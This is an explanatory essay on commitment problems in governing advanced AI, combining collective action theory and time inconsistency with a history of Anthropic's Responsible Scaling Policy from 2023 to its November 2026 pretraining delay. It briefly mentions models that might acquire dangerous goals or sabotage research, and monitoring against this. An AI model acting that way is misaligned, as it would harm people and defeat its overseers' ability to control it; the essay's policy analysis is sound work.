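# Commitment problems in governing advanced AI when costs are delayed and widely distributed

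## What a commitment problem is and why AI is said to have one

A commitment problem arises when a promise or bargain would benefit everyone involved but fails because the people relying on it expect the promiser to break it later. Economists have used the idea to explain why people spend money they had set aside as savings, and political scientists have used it to explain why states sometimes fight when both would prefer peace. Writers on AI governance (the laws, treaties and company policies that guide the development of artificial intelligence) now apply it to advanced AI.

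Those who say AI has a commitment problem argue, roughly, that building more capable systems brings gains now, and that a large part of those gains goes to a few companies, their investors and the governments that host them. Many of the harms would come later and fall on nearly everyone. These harms include accidents, misuse, lost jobs and, in the worst scenarios, the loss of human control over the systems. On this view, a company or government can easily promise restraint while the moment for it is distant. When that moment comes, keeping the promise means giving up gains immediately, and the people who would benefit from restraint are scattered, so the company or government breaks its promise.

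*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, stresses that cooperation on safety needs commitment over years or decades, while political systems work on much shorter timescales. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, focuses more on who organises. It lists a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and complains that in each case one side was organised and the public was not. Short political timescales and an unorganised public are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

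### Why large groups leave their interests undefended

The standard explanation for why the public does not take part comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if all of them are rational and would gain. This contradicted a belief then common across the social sciences. Someone in a large group knows that their own effort will make no noticeable difference and that they will enjoy whatever the others achieve anyway, so each person waits for the rest to act. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each person does better by leaving it to others. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding.

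Suppose each of *n* people can contribute an amount *c* to a common good, and each contribution brings a benefit *b* to every member of the group. If *b* is smaller than *c*, contributing leaves a person *c − b* worse off, whatever the others do. If *nb* is larger than *c*, each person is still better off by *nb − c* if everyone contributes than if nobody does. Both conditions can easily hold in a large group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that in real cases, whether contributing leaves a person worse off can depend on what others do. A person with no police at all might gain by joining a vigilante group, but would still rather not pay once millions of others fund a police force.

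Olson thought small groups could sometimes manage to cooperate, though usually less than would be best for them. He thought large groups need either compulsion or what he called selective incentives, benefits that go only to people who join. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, was one of his examples: any veteran gets the bonus that its lobbyists win, but only members get the clubhouse and the group insurance. Groups without such incentives stay silent, and his examples included consumers, taxpayers, migrant farm workers and "multitudes with an interest in peace". People whom badly built AI would harm seem to belong on that list. They may be worse placed than consumers, who know that they are consumers, because future victims of AI do not yet know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton textbook chapter on interest groups, makes the same point about future victims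 of gun violence.

Two passages in Olson's book qualify this argument. In a 1971 appendix, he accepted that politicians seeking votes may propose measures for people who have no organisation, though he still thought organisation mattered a good deal. In a footnote on utopian movements, he observed that a member who expects an infinite benefit, such as heaven on earth, can rationally contribute even in a large group, because a tiny share of an infinite benefit outweighs any ordinary sacrifice. The same reasoning applies to someone who expects a catastrophe, which may partly explain why people who fear extinction from AI organise while people who fear more ordinary harms mostly do not.

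### Which kind of politics AI safety rules belong to

A cost or benefit is concentrated when it falls heavily on a few people, and diffuse when it falls lightly on many. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation into four kinds of politics by whether the costs and the benefits are each concentrated or diffuse. DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), describes the four kinds, and a Stanford teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives an example policy for each.

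| Benefits of the policy | Costs of the policy | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Rivers and harbors projects |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes |

A rule that requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, to test, delay or abandon a system fits most naturally under entrepreneurial politics. A handful of firms bear the costs, and each member of the public gains a little safety. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes a hypothetical air-pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and benefits about 340 million people by an average of $10 each. The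 benefits total $3.4 billion and the costs $80 million, but the companies are still likely to lobby much harder than the public. "Entrepreneurial" refers to a legislator or campaigner who can change this because they find it worthwhile to organise the people who would benefit.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, worries about regulatory capture, a problem closer to client politics in which industry steers regulation to its own advantage. It borrows the example of the bootlegger and the Baptist, who both favoured bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptist out of conviction and the bootlegger because the bans brought him customers. A licensing scheme that a large AI developer can easily afford and a start-up cannot would fit this pattern, since the large developer would gain and consumers would pay. This seems a real possibility for particular rules, but it is a much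 less convincing description of a rule that would stop the largest developers from finishing a model on which they have already spent billions.

DeLong relays a harder objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks about the common case in which nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. AI fits that description better than most subjects. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops Wilson's distinction altogether, on the ground that politics itself shapes who bears the costs, and sorts issues by which side has organised. By that test, AI safety rules start out as entrepreneurial politics and drift towards interest group politics as safety advocates found organisations, though the future victims remain unorganised in both cases.

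### Where broken promises come from

Unlike everything discussed so far, promises depend on the passage of time. A promiser might go back on one for at least four different reasons, which can look identical from outside.

Present bias is the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In a hypothetical case, five firms are building a risky AI system. Halting the project would cost them $2 billion each, or $10 billion in total, on the day of the halt. Going ahead would later cost 300 million people $100 each, or $30 billion in total. The decision belongs to a government that counts everyone's dollars equally but weights everything after the present at 0.3.

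A year beforehand, both costs lie in the future, so the government counts halting as 0.3 × 10 = 3 and going ahead as 0.3 × 30 = 9. It promises to halt. On the day, the cost of halting is immediate and counts in full, as 10, while the harm is still in the future and counts as 9. The government therefore lets the project go ahead, even though it has learned nothing new and its promise was sincere.

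The reversal happens only if the harm is larger than the cost of halting, but not by too much. With a weight of 0.3, the promise fails when the harm is between 1 and about 3.3 (1/0.3) times the cost. A harm of $40 billion would have counted as $12 billion on the day, so the government would still have halted. Present bias therefore mainly threatens restraint when the harm is moderately larger than the cost, at least if the government believes its own estimates.

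Exponential discounting, which multiplies a cost by the same factor for every year of delay, does not have this effect. Suppose the factor is 0.95 and the harm comes ten years after the date of the halt. Five years before that date, the halt counts as 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.7 and the harm as 30 × 0.95¹⁵ = 13.9. On the date itself, they count as 10 and 30 × 0.95¹⁰ = 18.0. Both figures have grown in the same proportion, so the harm outweighs the halt by a factor of about 1.8 on both dates and on any date in between. With a much heavier discount, such as a factor of 0.8, the harm counts as only 3.2 on the date of the halt, and the government would prefer to go ahead. But it would have had the same preference five years earlier, when the halt counted as 3.3 and the harm as 1.1, so it would never have wanted to promise a halt.

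The general result is due to the economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up and who, at each date *τ*, wants to maximise

∫ λ(*t* − *τ*) · *u*[*C*(*t*), *t*] d*t*,

where *u* is the satisfaction from consuming *C* at date *t*, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away *t* is from the present. The best plan makes the weighted satisfaction from one extra unit equal at all dates. As *τ* moves forward the weights shift, and the consumer who looks again may find a different plan best. Strotz showed that the original plan survives every later review only if λ shrinks at a constant proportional rate, so that λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ. This is exponential discounting, and he called it the harmony case. Caring more about particular calendar dates does no damage. His example was champagne on his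 birthday, which may matter more to him than champagne on another day, but does so from whatever distance he looks at it.

Strotz also assumed that the consumer's expectations about the future all come true. A government that drops a planned halt because new tests show the system is safe is therefore not inconsistent in his sense, since it is responding to new information. But a developer tempted to abandon a halt can usually cite some new test result too, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the decision came from the evidence or the temptation.

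Whether there is a reversal also depends on who decides. If the five firms made the decision themselves, they would compare their $10 billion with whatever part of the $30 billion a court might make them pay. If that part is zero, the harm costs them nothing and they prefer to go ahead at every date, so there is no reversal to explain.

People can also be tempted to break a promise when nobody discounts the future. Suppose one of the five firms promises to halt and gains advantages worth $3 billion beforehand because, for example, careful people want to work there and a regulator holds off. Keeping the promise would then cost the firm $2 billion, so making and keeping it would leave the firm $1 billion ahead. But once the firm has the $3 billion, it does better to break the promise and avoid the cost. If the staff and the regulator foresee this, they withhold the $3 billion, and a bargain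 that would have benefited everyone involved never happens. Economists call a plan time inconsistent if it is best for the planner when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, whether or not the planner is biased. The best-known example in economics is a government's promise to keep inflation low. Correcting short-sightedness would not solve the problem here, because the firm isn't short-sighted, but needing its good reputation again next year might give it enough reason to keep the promise.

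Promises also fail when somebody else takes over. The minister who promised the halt may still support it but be out of office, replaced by a successor who has always disagreed with it. The remark about political timescales in *The AI Risk Spectrum* seems to fit this explanation at least as well as it fits bias. Companies have the same difficulty when a board changes or a new investor arrives.

The remaining source is distrust between rivals. Two firms may each be willing to halt if the other does, yet both go ahead for fear of halting alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that coordination on AI is harder than past arms control for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It distinguishes two situations by what an actor would gain from breaking an agreement that everyone else keeps. If the gain is positive, the agreement needs penalties. If it is zero or negative for every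 actor, universal restraint can sustain itself, but the parties lack assurance about each other. Such an agreement may mostly need good verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its word. Which of these situations applies to frontier AI remains open. The paper argues informally that two of its five conditions for a tragedy are plausible for frontier AI, but does not establish them in general. Agreements between states are further complicated because a state can decline to join a treaty at all, or expect to become strong enough to abandon it.

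### How the two problems make each other worse

Strotz's consumer has a commitment problem without anyone to free ride on. The philosopher David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the opposite case in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand cannot, because each "would lay the whole burden on others". Hume's neighbours have a collective action problem even if they all decide at the same time. In a collective action problem, people fail to contribute to something they all want, whereas in a commitment problem they rightly decline to rely on a promise that would help them.

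A binding contract would solve many collective action problems. Each of the five firms could agree to halt if the other four do, and accept a penalty larger than anything it might gain by cheating. If the firms cannot bind themselves, they lose this remedy and are in the same position as Hume's neighbours. Collective action problems also make commitment problems worse, because a diffuse public is a poor enforcer. None of the 300 million people will spend more than $100 worth of effort to hold the government to its promise, and most will spend nothing, while each firm has $2 billion at stake in the decision. The government therefore faces very little penalty for breaking its word.

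Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes how waiting makes this worse. Officials mostly learn what harm a technology does by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also brings the industry money, jobs in many districts and public sympathy, which help it win political fights. By the time officials know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. A plan to wait for evidence and then regulate can therefore fail even if officials remain committed to it. The argument assumes that the industry is politically united, and Callander suggests that regulators might keep it divided.

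Long delays may leave the people who would have to act with no shared interest in acting. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a collective action problem requires that every member of the group end up worse off than if all had contributed. Climate change meets that condition if the members are nations, which persist, but it may not if they are people, because those who are old and rich now pass the harm on to later generations and never suffer for it. The entry calls this "worse than" a collective action problem. If harm from AI arrived within ten years, it would fall partly on the people now deciding about it, and a bargain among them could in principle work. If it took two generations to arrive, the people harmed would have nobody to bargain with.

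### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement that removes a future option or makes it less attractive, such as a penalty, a treaty or an independent agency. Two economists developed the idea separately in the mid-1950s. Thomas Schelling, in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up choices. A general who burns the bridges behind his army cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to take it into account. Strotz considered how a person might bind their own later self, and took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to shipwreck, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

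Strotz saw two sensible responses to a foreseeable change of heart. One is to precommit, either by ruling out the option one would later be tempted to take or by arranging a penalty for taking it. The other is to give up the ideal plan and choose the best plan one will actually follow, which for a government might mean promising a smaller precaution. People do pay to precommit. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* cites the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor households preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts at retail prices, although keeping a larger stock at home would have been cheaper.

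A commitment is credible when breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, divides commitment devices into soft ones, which change the incentives, and hard ones, which remove an option. A device may need the consent of one party or several, and it may apply unconditionally or depend on what others do. One of the five firms could make a hard, unconditional commitment on its own by destroying its only copy of the risky system. If all five signed a contract to deposit $3 billion, and any firm that went ahead while the others halted lost its deposit, the commitment would be soft, joint and conditional.

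The firm that destroys its copy takes a considerable risk, because the other four can carry on and take its customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on how AI systems might interact badly, warns that others can exploit an inflexible promise to cooperate, citing the "Endless Shrimp" offer that some have blamed for the bankruptcy of the restaurant chain Red Lobster. The joint contract avoids this danger but needs someone to hold the deposits and someone to check who has halted. The report also notes that an actor can use commitment to push risks onto others, and that rivals may race to commit first to incompatible positions.

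Governments turn most readily to delegation, which means giving the decision to a body that does not share the temptation. For AI, Callander proposes an independent agency, preferably one that exists before the industry becomes powerful, with rules that make it hard for a bare majority of legislators to interfere. He acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency, so the choice of agency and staff matters a good deal.

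The political theorist Jon Elster did most to apply the story of Ulysses to politics. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he treated constitutions and central banks as ways for an electorate to bind itself. He partly retracted this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that people who write constitutions often mean to bind others, such as future majorities, and not themselves. His doubt applies with some force to AI, because a legislature that makes an AI safety law hard to repeal is mostly binding its successors, who may want different things. There can still be a case for doing so, since a change of office-holder is one way promises fail, and some of the people the law protects are too young to vote. But the case has to rest on the interests of those people, because the successors, unlike Ulysses, never agreed to be bound. Unlike him, they can also often undo the restriction.

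## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to commit itself to restraint before any law required it. On 19 September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to hold back its models if they became dangerous faster than the company could make them safe. In February 2026 it made any such promise depend on what its competitors were doing. Nine months later it delayed training a new model, although apparently no promise obliged it to.

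### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a capability and the safeguards it would require, and agrees to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready in time. People can agree to this fairly easily, because anyone who thinks the capability is decades away expects never to have to act on the promise. The same people may want to reconsider if the capability arrives sooner than they expected.

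Under its original policy, Anthropic set a capability threshold, such as enough knowledge of biology to help somebody make a dangerous weapon, and tested its models against it. If a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run a copy. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

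Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it hoped to fill them in once it understood such systems better, as it recalled in a post explaining its later rewrite of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). For the most dangerous models, then, it had mostly promised to decide on its commitments later. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

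The tests had to catch a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic was supposed to retest whenever effective compute, a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to flag a model at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the tests would flag it at 10. A model that passed at just under 10 could then grow to just under 40 before its next test, which is still below 60.

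In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy on the policy's web page and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and in one domain the company had not designed the tests around the sixfold margin, which its methods could not predict with any confidence. It judged that these lapses had put no one at much risk. The second version of the policy dropped the margin and doubled the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic's explanation that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing is plausible, but the company was still extending a deadline it had missed.

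### Ways out of the promise

Anthropic's original 2023 policy included an escape clause. The company could substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and more AI would help prevent it. Anthropic would loosen them only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

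The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) renewed the commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another frontier developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

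The trigger had therefore changed from a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe to an ordinary competitor behaving badly. The new clause also had a flaw that the old one mostly lacked. Two developers might each sincerely believe that the other was about to cross a threshold without safeguards, and each could lower its own safeguards in response. The first to do so would give the other a reason to follow, so its belief would come true even if it had initially been wrong.

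OpenAI adopted a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is somewhat stricter than Anthropic's footnote because it applies only after a release that everybody can see and limits how far OpenAI may relax its requirements, but OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions are met.

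Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the general pledge but no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users misusing a model, or from the model's own behaviour, and seldom from theft. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders had little way to tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the requirement on its merits or could not meet it in time.

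### What version 3.0 took away and what it added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The company attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now argued that the public cares about the total risk, and that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped alone. So it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

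The gap between what Anthropic recommends to the industry and what it plans to do itself grows as models become more dangerous. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even users backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan for such models promises a programme of work rather than that result: ambitious security research, keeping and analysing records of all its critical development work, assessing its models'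 behaviour, improving its internal attempts to break its safeguards, and publishing what it finds.

The policy now relies heavily on two new publications. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments, although the company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. By April 2026 it had reached two of them, including the launch of the security research projects.

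Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In them it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and admit gaps between its practice and its recommendations. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to riskier competitors, it must also describe how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model able to accelerate research dramatically and Anthropic has cut significant material from the public version.

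What remains of the promise to pause is in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

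| Policy | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and seek regulation |
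| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards, but must keep them above the competitor's |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or every relevant competitor is demonstrably careful | Must delay until its own safeguards are adequate |

The older clauses, and OpenAI's, impose a duty but release the company from it when a competitor misbehaves. The 2026 appendix requires Anthropic to delay only when competitors are far behind or well behaved. It therefore requires no delay in the case that people worry about most, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. The appendix's second promise does suit firms that would each halt if the others did, but no firm would have to act on it until each had strong evidence of what the others were doing internally.

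Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, but none of the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4 restored a general promise to pause. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remained free to pause in situations the appendix did not cover and would "strongly consider" doing so. The company described this addition as a clarification. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research and let Anthropic show its complete Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance, as it had previously promised.

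### Do Anthropic's reasons justify the change?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, some better than others. One was that capability thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing these tests does not establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and the company has usually built a more powerful model by the time such studies finish.

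This seems true, and it explains why crossing a threshold did not alarm governments and other companies the way Anthropic had hoped. It is a weaker reason for giving up the pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, so ambiguity had not stopped the promise from working inside the company. Since 2024 it had also required a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, so doubt counted against the model. One could reply that this rule would eventually halt harmless models too, because nobody can prove them harmless. But the rewritten policy did not remove the ambiguity, since Anthropic had to revise its threshold for automated research in both April and July.

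The company also complained that governments had acted slowly and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, though it credits policies like its own with influencing laws in California, New York and the European Union. By late 2026, however, voters had turned against the AI industry in the midterm elections, and the White House had published an accord on superintelligence. If slow governments were a reason to withdraw the promise in February, these changes should be some reason to restore part of it.

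Another reason is that no company can achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting SL5, RAND's highest security standard, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Yet in its policy Anthropic mostly recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, even for the most capable models. An if-then commitment also already covers safeguards that a developer cannot put in place, because it requires the developer to pause. If the safeguards are impossible, the pause will be longer and more expensive, perhaps indefinite, but that is a reason to abandon the promise only if a long pause by one company would do harm.

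So the case against pausing alone depends mostly on the claim that it would give less careful rivals the lead. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives illustrative numbers. If the transition to advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with anyone else, then pausing alone looks like a bad bet.

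Whether a pause improves the chance of success depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that chance is 80% if Anthropic leads without pausing, 90% if it pauses and keeps the lead, and 60% if it loses the lead. If *s* is the chance that Anthropic loses the lead by pausing, the chance of success with a pause is 90(1 − *s*) + 60*s*, or 90 − 30*s*, per cent. This is better than 80% as long as *s* is below one third. That might easily be true of a pause of a few weeks, but almost certainly not of a pause of two years. The argument therefore supports refusing to promise an open-ended pause, but it does not rule out promising a pause of limited length, which Anthropic could have done and did not. The clause about being clearly ahead is the closest it came to such a promise.

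Another problem is that each developer makes these estimates itself and can believe that it is the careful one. If each of five firms estimates 80% for itself and 60% for the others, all five will refuse to stop alone, even though at most one of them can be the most careful. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others rush ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

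### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

An if-then commitment can also distort the testing it depends on, because the company that would pay for the precaution usually decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. In a hypothetical case, a pause would cost a developer $2 billion. If it wrongly declares that its model falls short of the threshold, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out, which would cost it $5 billion in lost reputation. The expected cost of the false declaration is $0.5 billion, so the company does better by making it. Removing that incentive would require at least a 40% chance that outsiders catch the error, and the more ambiguous the tests are, the less likely they are to catch it. This can happen without anyone lying, since a team with reasonable doubts in both directions can find the convenient ones more persuasive.

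Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of junior research work. It admitted in the same notice that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. It had also applied the ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that they were required. Both precautions were manageable, however. Anthropic says that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and these cases are weak evidence of what it would have done if the precaution had been a long halt.

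The strongest argument for version 3.0 may be that it weakens this incentive. A company that must stop when it admits to serious danger has a good reason not to admit it. Under the new rules, Anthropic can report that its models pose a significant risk and still carry on, so it has less reason to hide the risk. Readers may learn more from a frank report than from a threshold that a company never reports crossing, but the report need not lead to any restraint.

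Some of the incentive remains, because the outside review and the appendix's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In July, Anthropic defined these as models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that had plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate is demanding because growth compounds. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, with three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9²) in the same period.

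The July version also covered the case where AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and argues that a steady overall rate gives no particular reason to expect it. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also means Anthropic would not have to declare the threshold crossed in a case where AI is already doubling the speed of its research.

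### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in an essay that also proposed new legislation. Press reports partly ran them together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to the release of a model, but the passages of the essay that it and StanislavKrym quote describe separate measures:

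- Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend.
- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Here the condition was a standard of quality and the six weeks did not apply.
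- It had delayed the full use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company decides when the condition is met. He added that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it.

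In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspected that his model slightly understated the effect. Anthropic's researchers can continue all their other work during the wait. If the company kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, he thought it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei had proposed legally requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, which on Lifland's estimates would produce a delay of about two months.

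Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was more critical of the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the AI companies to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50. He now thought the proposal was closer to 85, and that the driver needed to stop. Even if six more generations of models came before the dangerous ones, as he assumed for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

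Investors do not seem to have thought the delay ruinous for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares, which had begun trading only that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since there were also rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking. Reassigning staff may have cost Anthropic more than the delay did. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, many of whom could otherwise have been improving its products.

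Outsiders also had trouble checking how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. By then, Anthropic had given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access to its models similar to that of employees. These evaluators might be able to settle the question, which no one outside the company could have done in 2023.

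### Restraint without a promise

The delay counts against the most pessimistic view of voluntary restraint, that a company always takes the next step if nothing prevents it. Anthropic waited even though version 3.4 did not clearly require it to. The duty to delay applies only when the company is well ahead or all its relevant rivals are careful, and Amodei himself described the race as close. Someone who trusts the company's management could reasonably conclude that the old promise was never what restrained it.

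But a promise to pause also matters because other companies might rely on it. Suppose that OpenAI would slow down for six months if it could count on Anthropic doing the same. Anthropic announced its delay only after it had begun, may end it in January and has not promised to repeat it, so OpenAI would learn very little from it. A six-week delay is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if a pause threatened its survival. Admittedly, the 2023 promise was not much more reliable, and it also fell short of a credible commitment. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and under the current rules the company need only publish a change by the day it takes effect. Breaking the promise has never carried any penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

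Amodei (2026) answers, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that one company's conduct can change how the others behave. He calls this the "race to the top", meaning that a company can show responsible practices to be possible and let competition spread them. He does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

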